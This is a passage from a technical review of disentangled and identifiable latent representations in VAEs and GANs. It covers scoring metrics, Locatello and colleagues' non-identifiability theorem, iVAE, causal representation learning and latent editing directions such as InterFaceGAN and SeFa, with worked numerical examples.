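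The middle part, the *total correlation*, measures how far the joint distribution of all coordinates is from what it would be if they were independent. For two normally distributed coordinates with correlation ρ, it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is zero at ρ = 0 and 0.83 nats at ρ = 0.9. Penalising it pushes the coordinates towards independence. This need not remove any detail, since independent coordinates can carry as much information as dependent ones. But when the real factors are correlated, like the slant and stroke width of handwriting, a code with one coordinate for each factor has a positive total correlation and is penalised.

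The last part, the *coordinate-wise divergence*, keeps the overall distribution of each coordinate close to the prior. In the example with ρ = 0.9, it is zero if both coordinates have a standard normal distribution, because it doesn't depend on the correlation between them. A moderate penalty should remove little detail, because the encoder can still transmit more by narrowing its estimate for each image. The penalty also makes a traversal from −3 to 3 more likely to stay among codes that the decoder received in training.

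β-TCVAE applies the extra weight β only to the total correlation and leaves the other two parts at their usual weight of 1. Estimating the total correlation is difficult because q(z) depends on the entire dataset. Chen, Li and colleagues approximate it from small batches, and FactorVAE, a method published around the same time with an equivalent objective, trains an additional discriminator to do so.

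Chen, Li and colleagues tested β-TCVAE on drawn shapes and rendered faces. It balanced disentanglement and fit to the data better than β-VAE did, and it had the highest median disentanglement score of the methods they compared. Scores varied a lot between runs, though, and the worse half could still be poor. In a separate test, they made some combinations of head angle and elevation up to four times as common as others. This lowered the chance of getting a disentangled model, but β-TCVAE still did better than β-VAE and InfoGAN.

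The celebrity photographs yielded 15 attributes, including baldness and skin colour. Some attributes shared a coordinate. One coordinate controlled both moustaches and glasses, and another controlled both smiles and shadows. Chen, Li and colleagues showed such attributes with traversals in only one direction, which makes each attribute appear to have its own coordinate.

### Scoring disentanglement

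Because results varied so much, researchers needed a score that could compare many runs without anyone looking at pictures. Higgins and colleagues proposed one based on pairs of images that share a single factor, such as size. It averages the differences between the paired images' codes and trains a simple classifier to guess from that average which factor was shared. Chen, Li and colleagues object that the score doesn't check whether a factor is encoded in just one coordinate.

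Their alternative is the *mutual information gap* (MIG). For each known factor v, it takes the coordinate that shares the most information with v, subtracts the information shared by the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy:

gap(v) = [I(z_best; v) − I(z_next; v)] / H(v)

Suppose a factor is size, with four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. If the coordinate most informative about size shares 1.5 bits with it and the next most informative shares 0.3, dividing the difference by the entropy gives a gap of (1.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6. If the second coordinate also shared 1.5 bits, the gap would be zero. The mutual information gap (MIG) is the average of these gaps over all known factors and ranges from 0 to 1.

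*DCI*, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One trains a model to predict every known factor from the code and records how important each coordinate is to each prediction. For coordinate i, let Pᵢₖ be the share of its total importance that goes to factor k. With K factors, its disentanglement score is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σₖ Pᵢₖ log_K Pᵢₖ

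which is 1 if the coordinate matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. With two factors and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.53. The overall disentanglement score is an average that gives more weight to more important coordinates. Completeness asks the reverse question, whether each factor depends on a single coordinate, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

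MIG and DCI disentanglement can give opposite results. A coordinate might have four well-separated values, one for each combination of two independent yes-or-no factors, such as glasses and a hat. If the other coordinates carry nothing, the gap for each factor is 1, so the MIG is 1, but the DCI disentanglement score is 0 because the coordinate is equally useful for predicting both factors. If instead two coordinates both encode glasses and nothing else, each has a perfect DCI disentanglement score, but the gap for glasses is 0.

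Both scores require the true value of every factor for every image used, because we can't calculate I(z; v) or train a predictor of v without knowing v. In practice, this largely restricts them to images drawn by a program. Chen, Li and colleagues' experiments used drawn shapes with 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis, and these values were recorded for every image. They left the three types of shape out of the score, so a coordinate that mixed shape with size could still have scored well.

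A model's score also depends on which factors are listed. If the list contains horizontal and vertical position, a model with one coordinate for each diagonal scores badly, though it would score well if the list contained the diagonals instead. So these scores measure agreement with a chosen list, not whether people can use the coordinates.

### Supplying the factors during training

If known factors are needed to evaluate a code, they may as well be used in training. Theory also supports using them, since Locatello and colleagues showed in 2019 that a disentangled code cannot be identified from unlabelled data without further assumptions. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* cites that result and presents Aux-VAE, a method for scientific datasets in which only some of the factors are recorded.

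Aux-VAE reserves one coordinate for each recorded factor. The coordinate's prior is centred on the recorded value for that image instead of on zero, and its variance is 1/n for n training images. With about 16,000 images, the standard deviation is about 0.008 for factors scaled from 0 to 1, so the coordinate has very little freedom. Additional penalties, based on correlations between powers of the variables, tie each reserved coordinate to its own factor and discourage it from tracking the others. They also discourage the remaining coordinates from duplicating the recorded factors. The remaining coordinates may stay entangled with one another and capture variation that the records omit.

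The main test used simulated telescope images of galaxies, 33 × 33 pixels each, with five factors: brightness, radius, two components of the distortion caused by gravity, and telescope blur. The comparison included β-VAE, which receives no factors, and IDVAE, a 2021 method that receives them. Later tests used two standard datasets, Cars3D and dSprites (the drawn shapes). The main score, LDS, divides each factor's highest correlation with any coordinate by the sum of its correlations with all coordinates, then averages over factors. The figures in brackets are for an older score, SAP, which measures how much better the best coordinate predicts a factor than the next best does.

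| Data and factors supplied | Aux-VAE | IDVAE | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, all five | 0.88 (0.81) | 0.65 (0.72) | 0.48 (0.39) |
| Galaxies, radius and distortion | 0.94 (0.89) | 0.73 (0.74) | – |
| Galaxies, brightness and blur | 0.81 (0.84) | 0.59 (0.68) | – |
| Cars3D | 0.93 (0.85) | 0.67 (0.55) | 0.21 (0.18) |
| dSprites | 0.83 (0.78) | 0.39 (0.43) | 0.26 (0.27) |

Aux-VAE has the highest score in every row, but the margins need careful interpretation. β-VAE is trained without the factors, so its low scores are expected. The paper also introduces LDS, which rewards correlations much like those in Aux-VAE's training penalties. With all five galaxy factors, Aux-VAE leads IDVAE by 0.23 on LDS but only 0.09 on SAP.

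LDS can also miss a coordinate that captures several factors, because its formula scores each factor separately. The paper recommends LDS partly because SAP may overlook such a coordinate. If one coordinate were the sum of radius and brightness, and no other coordinate correlated with either, both factors would get the top LDS score of 1.

Another experiment tests more directly which coordinates the decoder uses, by adding random noise either to the reserved coordinates or to the rest and measuring how much the reconstruction deteriorates. When all five factors were supplied, adding noise to the remaining coordinates made no difference. When only brightness and blur were supplied, it made the reconstruction much worse, as would be expected if those coordinates had come to encode radius and distortion. Without added noise, reconstruction stayed about as good as β-VAE's, whereas IDVAE's deteriorated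 when important factors were missing because it had no spare coordinates to encode them.

The traversals are less conclusive. With only radius and distortion supplied, the spare coordinates together tracked brightness, which varies tenfold in this dataset. Yet moving them one at a time produced no noticeable change in the images, so here again an unchanged row of images did not mean that the coordinate carried no information.

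### Sparse codes that share coordinates within a class

Labeling every image with a factor such as heel height is laborious, and heel height doesn't apply to shirts. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi, 2025) uses only class labels and lets different classes use different coordinates.

Sangari Abiz and colleagues start from variational sparse coding, a VAE whose prior sets each coordinate to exactly zero with a fixed probability and otherwise draws it from a standard normal distribution. For each image, the encoder outputs the probability γ that each coordinate is active. Two images of a 4 may activate different coordinates, which makes it hard to say which ones the model uses for 4s in general. So they add a penalty for differences in γ between images of the same class, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*,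 a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. If a coordinate has γ = 0.9 for one 4 and 0.1 for another, the penalty is 0.37 nats. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, it is only 0.01 nats. The penalty doesn't apply to the coordinate's value, so both 4s can use the same coordinate and still look different.

On handwritten digits, coordinate 2 controlled stroke thickness for all ten digits. Coordinate 6 was active mainly for 4s and 9s and moved the point where their strokes cross, and coordinate 20 changed the size of the lower loop in 3, 5 and 8. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, coordinate 10 controlled the length of upper-body garments, and coordinate 28 controlled the heels of boots, sandals and sneakers. InfoGAN and β-VAE look for factors that apply to the whole dataset and have no special provision for factors that apply to only some kinds of item, such as heels.

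The evidence consists mostly of traversals and of heat maps showing which coordinates each class activates. The maps are much more orderly than the original sparse model's, but the new penalty directly rewards this order. Some of the discoveries also predate the penalty, since the original model already had a coordinate for the lower loop of 3s and 5s. Boots, sandals and sneakers activate similar sets of coordinates, which is stronger evidence because the penalty only compares images within a class and so doesn't directly encourage similarity between the three kinds of shoe.

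## Why the data alone do not fix the latent coordinates

Every method in the previous section supplements ordinary training with a penalty, a restriction on the code or a set of labels. Some such addition is necessary because two models can generate the same outputs with the same probabilities and still have different coordinates. More data will not show which coordinates are right. A coordinate system is *identifiable* if the data distribution and the model's assumptions together allow only that one, so that retraining would recover it.

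### A rotation that fits equally well

Suppose a model generates rectangles from two numbers. Its outputs are the width and height, measured as differences from their averages, and it computes them as

x = Wz + noise, with W = [2, 0; 0, 1]

where z has a standard normal distribution. Raising the first coordinate by 1 adds 2 to the width and leaves the height alone.

Now rotate the code by 45 degrees and adjust W to compensate:

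W′ = [1.41, −1.41; 0.71, 0.71]

A standard normal distribution has the same shape in every direction, so the rotation does not change it. Ignoring the noise, the width has a variance of 2² = 4 in the first model and 1.41² + 1.41² = 4 in the second. The height has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the width in both models. Since the outputs are normally distributed around zero, their variances and correlation determine their distribution completely, so any dataset is equally probable under the two models.

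But the two models have different traversals. In the second model, raising the first coordinate by 1 adds 1.41 to the width and 0.71 to the height, so a reader would probably label it "size". Raising the second coordinate makes the rectangle narrower and taller. Inference also gives different codes. A rectangle of average height that is 2 units wider than average has the code (1, 0) in the first model and (0.71, −0.71) in the second. Each set of traversals describes its own model accurately, but nothing in the rectangle data favors either set.

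Any other angle would work too. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) describes this as a well-known problem in factor analysis, the classical statistical method that uses this linear model. Statisticians solve it by adding assumptions. For instance, they could require the columns of W to be at right angles, which is true of W but not of W′, but this would select the first model only by convention.

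A neural network decoder can undo the rotation in its first layer, and it can also undo more complicated changes. Suppose we rotate each code around zero by 90 degrees for every unit of its distance from zero. Every ring of codes turns as a whole, so the blob keeps its distribution. The codes (1, 0) and (2, 0), which were 1 apart, move to (0, 1) and (−2, 0), which are 2.24 apart. If the decoder begins by undoing the twist, the outputs stay the same, but the straight traversal between the two codes becomes part of a spiral.

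### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

Rotations preserve round distributions, but choosing a prior that isn't round does not avoid the problem. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) proves this for any prior with a density and at least two coordinates, all independent. For any such prior, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, while almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

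The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each coordinate by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. The result is still standard normal, but every coordinate is now a mixture of all the old ones.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, coordinate by coordinate, to get back to the original prior.

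Only the third step, the rotation, mixes coordinates, and the other steps cannot unmix them. Suppose the codes are spread uniformly over a square, and take the point (0.5, 0.9). In normal values this is (0, 1.28), a 45-degree rotation turns it into (−0.91, 0.91), and converting back gives (0.18, 0.82). The point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.9) therefore changes one coordinate of the original code but both coordinates of the new one.

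Suppose a method has found a perfectly disentangled code. Another model has the same distribution of outputs but its true code is f(z), and the method's code is completely entangled relative to f(z). The outputs alone do not determine which of the two models produced them, so a method that receives only the outputs must be wrong about at least one.

The theorem allows any decoder, but a model whose decoder cannot undo f cannot represent the rival. The additive decoder of DRVI, the model of gene expression described earlier, is restricted in this way. After a 45-degree rotation, an output that was z₁² becomes ½(z₁ − z₂)², which contains the product z₁z₂, a term an additive decoder cannot compute. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. They argue that the assumptions must both restrict the model and be true of the data.

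Training can also favor one of two models that fit the data equally well. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* cites a 2019 finding by Rolinek and colleagues that standard disentanglement methods work only if the encoder treats the coordinates as independent for each image. In the rectangle example, with a noise variance of 1, the true posterior has independent coordinates in the first model and a correlation of 0.43 in the second. An encoder that cannot represent correlations therefore raises the VAE's loss by about 0.10 nats for the second model. But if both coordinates had equally large effects, with W = [1, 0; 0, 1], every rotation would give the same loss. That may be why Burgess and colleagues' argument about unequally useful factors could not explain how β-VAE separated horizontal from vertical position.

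### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained over 12,000 models to see how much such preferences help in practice. They used six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, with six penalty strengths each, on seven datasets. They trained each combination with 50 random seeds, which set random choices such as the initial weights. All the models had the same architecture, with ten latent coordinates.

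On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Taking penalty strength into account as well raised this by 22 percentage points to 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. Locatello and colleagues conclude that seeds and penalty strengths seem to matter more than the method, which is true of the two combined but not of strength alone. The seed's share is more troubling for anyone who trains a single model and publishes its traversals, because a lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

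The study also found no way to tell, without labels, which runs had disentangled well. Reconstruction error and other quantities calculated from unlabelled data had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. Copying good settings from a labelled dataset helped only a little. The setting that scored best with one seed did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when the dataset and score stayed the same, but only 59.3% of the time when the dataset changed. When the score changed too, the figure was 54.9%, hardly better than choosing at random.

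Stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation of codes sampled from the encoder. However, for all but one of the methods compared, they increased the total correlation of the encoder's *mean* codes. Researchers normally use the mean as an image's code, so they can get correlated coordinates from a method designed to make them independent.

The scores are another source of doubt. MIG and DCI disentanglement ranked the trained models similarly, but they give opposite results for some constructed codes. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that scores differ systematically and sometimes disagree about which codes are disentangled.

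If the objective favors no one code over the others, we would expect large differences between seeds. Such differences don't prove this, because some runs may have got stuck in worse solutions. Locatello and colleagues also tried only six preset strengths per method, so some methods might have done better with other strengths. They found no reliable evidence that more disentangled codes let a classifier learn from fewer examples, but they did not test whether people understood those codes better.

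### An observed variable that changes the prior

Extra information about each example can rule out the rotated model. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent signals from mixtures of them. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) pair every data point with an *auxiliary variable*, such as the time of measurement, and train a network to distinguish these pairs from ones with a random auxiliary variable. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) use the same idea in a VAE, the *identifiable VAE* (iVAE), whose prior depends on the auxiliary variable u. The coordinates are independent for each value of u, but their distributions change with u.

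Suppose the rectangles come from two factories, and u records which one. In factory A both coordinates of the first model have a variance of 1, and in factory B the first coordinate has a variance of 4. The rotated coordinates then have a correlation of −0.6 within factory B, so the assumption of independence rules out the rotated model. If factory B instead made wider rectangles on average but with the same variance as factory A, the rotated coordinates would be independent in both factories, and the data could not distinguish the two models. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that some mixing of coordinates remains possible whenever the codes are normally distributed and u changes only their means.

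Their main theorem needs more than two factories because it has to exclude nonlinear mixtures as well as rotations. With n coordinates and k changing quantities per coordinate, u must take at least nk + 1 values, and its effects must be varied enough that none is redundant. If both mean and variance change, the ten digit classes are enough for only four coordinates, which require 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 values, because five would require 11. The decoder must also be *injective*, meaning that no two codes give the same output, and the noise and the form of the prior must meet some technical conditions.

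Under these conditions, u fixes the code up to a linear mixture of fixed functions of the individual coordinates. To remove that mixture, Khemakhem and colleagues require a smoother decoder and require u to change more than the mean of each coordinate, such as its variance. Then only the order of the coordinates and a separate transformation of each remain undetermined. Size might be coordinate 3 in one run and coordinate 7 in the next, on a different scale and perhaps reversed, but it would not be mixed with pose.

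One simulation used time series of five independent signals, divided into 40 segments of 1,000 samples each and mixed by a neural network. Each recovered coordinate was then matched to a true signal. The average correlation was above 95% for the iVAE, while an ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE all failed to recover the signals. Only the iVAE had a prior that used the segment labels, so the comparison shows the value of those labels rather than a weakness in the other methods' training. The signals were also designed to meet the theorem's assumptions, and nobody can verify that photographs meet them.

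The guarantee does not extend to discrete data such as text. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed in the published paper that it did, but they later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their simulations suggest that the claim may still be true.

### Interventions on the factors

The methods so far mostly treat factors as independent, but real factors often influence one another. For example, one group of genes may activate another. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover both the factors and the causal relations between them. Ordinary data are not enough for this even if the factors are known, because two factors can be correlated in the same way whichever one causes the other.

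Experiments provide the missing information. Moran and Aragam give the example of Perturb-Seq, in which biologists use the gene-editing technique CRISPR to disrupt or activate chosen genes and then measure the activity of all the genes in each cell. A *perfect* intervention acts on a single factor and cuts it off from its causes, while a *soft* intervention changes the factor but leaves its causes some influence. In the rectangle model, an intervention that triples the spread of the first coordinate changes only the width. In the rotated model, the same intervention would have to change both coordinates, so knowing that it has a single target rules that model out.

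The results that Moran and Aragam review differ in what they require:

| Decoder | Relations between factors | Interventions | What they determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | One perfect intervention on every factor | The causal graph |
| Nonlinear, injective and differentiable | Linear, with normally distributed factors | One perfect intervention on every factor | The causal graph, and each factor up to its own transformation |
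| Nonlinear | Linear | Soft | Which factors are direct or indirect causes of which; the full graph only if it is sparse enough |
| Nonlinear | Not necessarily linear | Two perfect interventions on every factor, with clearly different effects | The factors and the causal graph |

For the first result, Squires and colleagues (2023) compare the inverse covariance matrix of the outputs with and without the intervention. If the intervention hits a factor with no causes of its own, the difference between the two matrices lies along a single direction, which determines how to calculate that factor from the outputs, up to scale. The method repeats this to find the order in which the factors influence one another. Squires and colleagues also proved that, even with a linear decoder, the graph cannot be recovered without at least one intervention on each factor.

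This condition is hard to meet because researchers usually don't know how many factors there are and so cannot be sure they have intervened on all of them. A drug or gene edit may also affect several factors at once, in which case the results in the table do not apply.

### Assumptions about the decoder or the prior

One assumption that needs neither labels nor experiments is that each factor has *anchor features*, which are outputs that depend on that factor alone. In the first rectangle model, the width and the height are both anchors, but in the rotated model each depends on both coordinates. Requiring anchors therefore excludes the 45-degree rotation. In the linear case, the result that Moran and Aragam describe requires at least two anchors per factor, but which outputs are anchors need not be known in advance. Moran and colleagues extended the approach to nonlinear decoders in 2022.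 Under some further conditions on the decoder and the correlations between factors, only the order of the factors and a separate transformation of each remain undetermined. Anchors are plausible for genes, since some may belong to a single biological process, but much less plausible for pixels, since moving an object, resizing it or changing the light can all affect the same pixel.

Another option is to replace the single round blob with a prior made of several distinct normal clusters, which generally changes when rotated. According to Moran and Aragam, Kivva and colleagues (2022) showed that such a prior can determine the factors up to order, shift and scale without auxiliary data. Kivva and colleagues also proved that if the decoder is injective and made of linear pieces, it is fixed up to a linear transformation and a shift of the code. These results are compatible with the theorem of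 Locatello and colleagues, which allows decoders of any form and assumes a prior with independent coordinates.

Even an identifiable coordinate may have no clear meaning. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, usually gives a well-defined answer, but Moran and Aragam note that its factors are often hard to interpret.

### Distances that do not depend on the coordinates

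Someone studying cells may only want to know which types of cell are most alike, not what any coordinate means. Ordinary latent distances are unreliable for comparing cell types. When Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues retrained a model of gene activity for *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, the clusters of cells were similar each time, but the distances between them changed considerably.

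They prove that geodesic distances under the pullback metric, which measures a latent path by the length of its decoded curve, are identifiable even though the coordinates are not. The proof has four assumptions:

- The latent space is compact (closed and bounded). In practice, one can restrict attention to a large enough region.
- The decoder is smooth and injective.
- Its Jacobian has full column rank, so a small step in any latent direction changes the output. A coordinate that the decoder ignores would violate this.
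- All the decoders under comparison can produce the same set of outputs.

If two models, a and b, give the same distribution of outputs, we can translate a code from a to b by decoding it with a and then finding the code that b decodes to the same output. Injectivity guarantees that there is only one. Translating a whole path this way gives a path in b that decodes to the same curve, so the two paths have the same length. The shortest path in one model therefore translates into the shortest path in the other. In the earlier example of the twisted code, the two codes are 1 apart before the twist and 2.24 apart after it. Their outputs are rectangles of equal height whose widths differ by 2, so the geodesic distance is 2 in both models.

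Angles and volumes are identifiable for the same reason. Ordinary straight-line distances are identifiable only if the decoder maps the latent space onto a flat surface, as a linear decoder does. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) finds that models can share the pullback metric even if they differ in architecture, loss function and training examples. These results do not make the coordinates identifiable, so we cannot use them to determine which direction is "size".

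Syrota and colleagues tested the theory by training 30 models from different seeds and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For every pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. The first test used three classes of handwritten digits and a model with a two-dimensional code and an injective decoder. The second used celebrity photographs and an ordinary VAE with 64 latent coordinates, whose decoder need not be injective, though they checked the rank of its Jacobian. Geodesic distances varied less than Euclidean distances in both tests, with t-statistics of −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the photographs.

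The reported p-values are 1.00 because Syrota and colleagues set up the test backwards, with "geodesic distances vary less" as the null hypothesis. Reversing it would make both results highly significant. Still, the t-statistics probably overstate the certainty, because all 100 pairs were measured in the same 30 models. The geodesics also used an ensemble of eight decoders per model, and averaging over decoders may have stabilised the distances for reasons unrelated to the theorem. The practical gain for traversals was small, since on the photographs the images along geodesics looked much like those along straight lines.

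Injectivity is the assumption most likely to fail. Flow and diffusion models satisfy it, according to Syrota and colleagues, but ordinary VAE decoders may not. If two distant codes decode to the same face, the distance from that face to another can depend on which code the encoder returns. The theorem also requires the models to have exactly the same output distribution, but retrained models match only approximately. Finding each geodesic numerically takes far more computation than subtracting two codes.

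Finally, the distances are unique only after someone has chosen how to compare outputs. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) lists the output space and its metric among the choices that determine the properties of representations based on geodesics. Pixel differences can be a poor choice for images, as with the photograph shifted sideways by two pixels. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units of measurement, which makes the choice easier. But changing the units can change the distances a lot. In the first rectangle model, a unit step has length 2 in the first coordinate and length 1 in the second. If the height were recorded in millimetres and the width still in centimetres, the second step would have length 10, and every retrained model would give that same length.

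## Finding meaningful directions in a trained GAN

After training, the generator is fixed, and so is the effect of any change to its code, although retraining the model can change its coordinates. Researchers can therefore search the trained generator's latent space for directions, which are vectors n such that replacing the code z with z + αn changes one recognisable property of the image. The number α sets the size of the change. A direction can combine many coordinates, so the method does not require a disentangled code.

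Searching for directions after training is also much cheaper than training a new generator. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues note in *GANSpace* (2020) that hardly any researchers could afford to train a model like BigGAN, a large generator covering a thousand kinds of object. Voynov and Babenko write in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020) that generators trained for disentanglement, such as InfoGAN, also tend to produce worse and less varied images. Diffusion models have since overtaken GANs, but many of the current methods for finding directions in diffusion models started with the work on GANs described here.

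### The latent spaces of StyleGAN

Much of this work uses StyleGAN, which Karras and colleagues introduced in 2019, or its successor StyleGAN2. These generators transform the code twice before using it, which gives three latent spaces:

- *Z* contains the original random codes z, 512 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution.
- *W* contains the codes w, also 512 numbers, that an eight-layer mapping network computes from z.
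- *S*, or StyleSpace, contains the *style parameters*. Each layer of the generator multiplies w by its own matrix and adds a constant, and the results control the strength of that layer's individual channels. A generator of 1024 × 1024 images has 9,088 style parameters.

The codes in Z have to follow a spherical distribution, whatever the training images look like, but the mapping network can give W any shape that helps the generator. Researchers sometimes feed a different w to each of the 18 layers, which gives a larger space called W+. They use it mainly for inversion and for mixing the styles of several images.

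Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, compared these spaces using the DCI scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Since these scores require known factors, they generated 500,000 faces and used pretrained classifiers to label attributes such as grey hair and lipstick. They kept the 31 attributes that were common enough:

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
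|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The generator calculates the style parameters directly from w, so S cannot contain information that W lacks. S scores higher because its coordinates match the attributes better. The scores may be somewhat inflated for all three spaces, since Wu and colleagues used only the 2% of faces with the highest classifier scores and the 2% with the lowest for each attribute.

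### Directions from labelled images

The obvious way to find a direction for "smile" is to compare the codes of smiling and unsmiling faces. *InterFaceGAN*, which Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) present in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, does this with a linear classifier. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, describe the procedure in more detail:

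1. Generate 500,000 faces and use a pretrained network to score them for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses.
2. For each attribute, take the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
3. Train a linear support vector machine on the codes of 70% of these faces. This finds a plane that separates the two groups in latent space.
4. Use the plane's *normal* n, the unit vector perpendicular to it, as the direction.

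The product nᵀz is the code's signed distance from the plane, and moving along n is the fastest way to increase it. On Progressive GAN, an older face generator without a mapping network, the planes classified 95.6% to 100% of the held-out extreme faces correctly. On the other 480,000 faces, accuracy was lower, from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. Many of those faces are ambiguous, so some of the errors may come from the labels. Accuracy for eyeglasses was 80.1%, but glasses are rare in the training photographs, and if fewer than 19.9% of the generated faces have them, always answering "no glasses" would be more accurate.

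The planes are still useful for editing. Moving a code along the pose direction turned the head gradually, although the classifier had only learned to distinguish left from right. The edits worked well near the plane, but beyond a distance of about 5 the face no longer looked like the same person. Codes that far out almost never occur under the prior, so the generator has had practically no training on them.

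A direction may also change an attribute that should stay the same. In Progressive GAN, making a face older tended to make it male. Shen and colleagues correct this by subtracting the part of the age direction that points along the gender direction:

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

If n₁ = (0.8, 0.6) is the direction for age and n₂ = (0, 1) is the direction for gender, their dot product is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the new direction is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0). It is perpendicular to n₂, so moving along it leaves the distance from the gender plane unchanged. But a step of length 1 along it raises the distance from the age plane by only 0.8, so the edit has to go 25% further than it would along n₁ to change age by the same amount.

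### Why perpendicular directions can still interfere

The correction would work perfectly if each attribute depended only on the distance from its plane, but generators are nonlinear. In the small decoder from earlier, which turns (z₁, z₂) into the three pixels (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂), the coordinate axes are perpendicular. At the code (3, 3), however, tiny steps along them change the pixels in the proportions (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). These changes are only 26 degrees apart because both mostly brighten the third pixel.

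Shen and colleagues' measurements suggest that real attributes are not quite linear either. They moved 2,000 Progressive GAN faces along each direction and scored them again. The eyeglasses direction raised the "male" score by 0.37, 63% of the increase from the gender direction. The gender direction raised the eyeglasses score by 0.08, 33% of the increase from the eyeglasses direction. If the scores were linear and all the steps had the same length, both percentages would equal the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

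In StyleGAN's W space, almost all the planes were already perpendicular, so the correction barely changed any direction. Making a face older still tended to add glasses, perhaps partly because older people in the training photographs wore them more often. In Z, where the planes were not perpendicular, the correction did remove the glasses. Shen and colleagues suggest that linear boundaries may not be very accurate in W, in which case a right angle between two of them would be weak evidence that the attributes can be changed separately.

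### Directions from the generator's weights and codes

InterFaceGAN can only find attributes for which someone has a classifier. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, introduce *SeFa*, which needs neither labels nor generated images. It uses only the weights of the generator's first layer, which computes

y = Az + b

Replacing z with z + αn adds αAn to y, whatever the starting code. If An were zero, the image would not change at all, so Shen and Zhou look for the unit vectors n that make An longest. Its squared length is

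‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn

To maximise this while keeping nᵀn = 1, they subtract λ(nᵀn − 1) and set the derivative with respect to n to zero:

2AᵀAn − 2λn = 0, and therefore AᵀAn = λn

The solutions are the *eigenvectors* of AᵀA, the vectors that this matrix rescales without turning. Multiplying both sides by nᵀ gives ‖An‖² = λ, so the eigenvector with the largest λ changes the first layer most. The next one changes it most among the directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. For example:

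A = [2, 1; 1, 2], AᵀA = [5, 4; 4, 5]

The eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71) with λ = 9 and (0.71, −0.71) with λ = 1. A unit step therefore changes y by 3 along the first and by 1 along the second.

AᵀA is the pullback metric of the first layer alone. Since that layer is linear apart from the constant b, the metric is the same at every code, so SeFa can find one set of directions for the entire latent space in under a second. For StyleGAN, A is the matrix that turns w into style parameters, and the user can choose which layers to include. In a GAN trained on cars, directions from the earliest layers mostly rotated the car, those from the middle layers changed its shape, and the last layers' directions changed its colour.

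In *GANSpace*, Härkönen and colleagues draw many random z, compute w for each, and use the principal components of these w codes as directions. This would be pointless in Z, where codes vary equally in every direction. BigGAN has no W, so they apply the analysis to the activations of an early layer and then use regression to find matching directions in z. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that SeFa roughly performs principal component analysis on the weights instead of the codes.

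The leading components capture variation that random directions miss. In a model of cats, Härkönen and colleagues found that randomising the first 8 of 512 components changed the pose and camera angle but kept the cat's appearance, while randomising the other 504 did the reverse. Randomising 8 randomly chosen directions instead changed almost nothing.

### Why a large change need not be a meaningful one

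SeFa ranks directions by how much they change the first layer's output, but later layers can amplify or suppress that change. GANSpace ranks them by how much w varies along them, but w can vary a lot in a direction that the generator mostly ignores. Neither ranking therefore measures how much the image changes. A direction that changes the image a lot can also combine several factors. GANSpace's second component for faces mixed head rotation with gender, although applying it only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation. *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) reports that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled and that independent component analysis gives better ones.

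Shen and Zhou asked ten annotators to judge the 50 strongest SeFa directions from each group of layers. For the last layers of a streetscape model, 36 directions changed the image obviously, but only 15 of them were meaningful. (The published caption has these two labels the other way round, presumably by mistake, since a direction can hardly be meaningful without visibly changing anything.)

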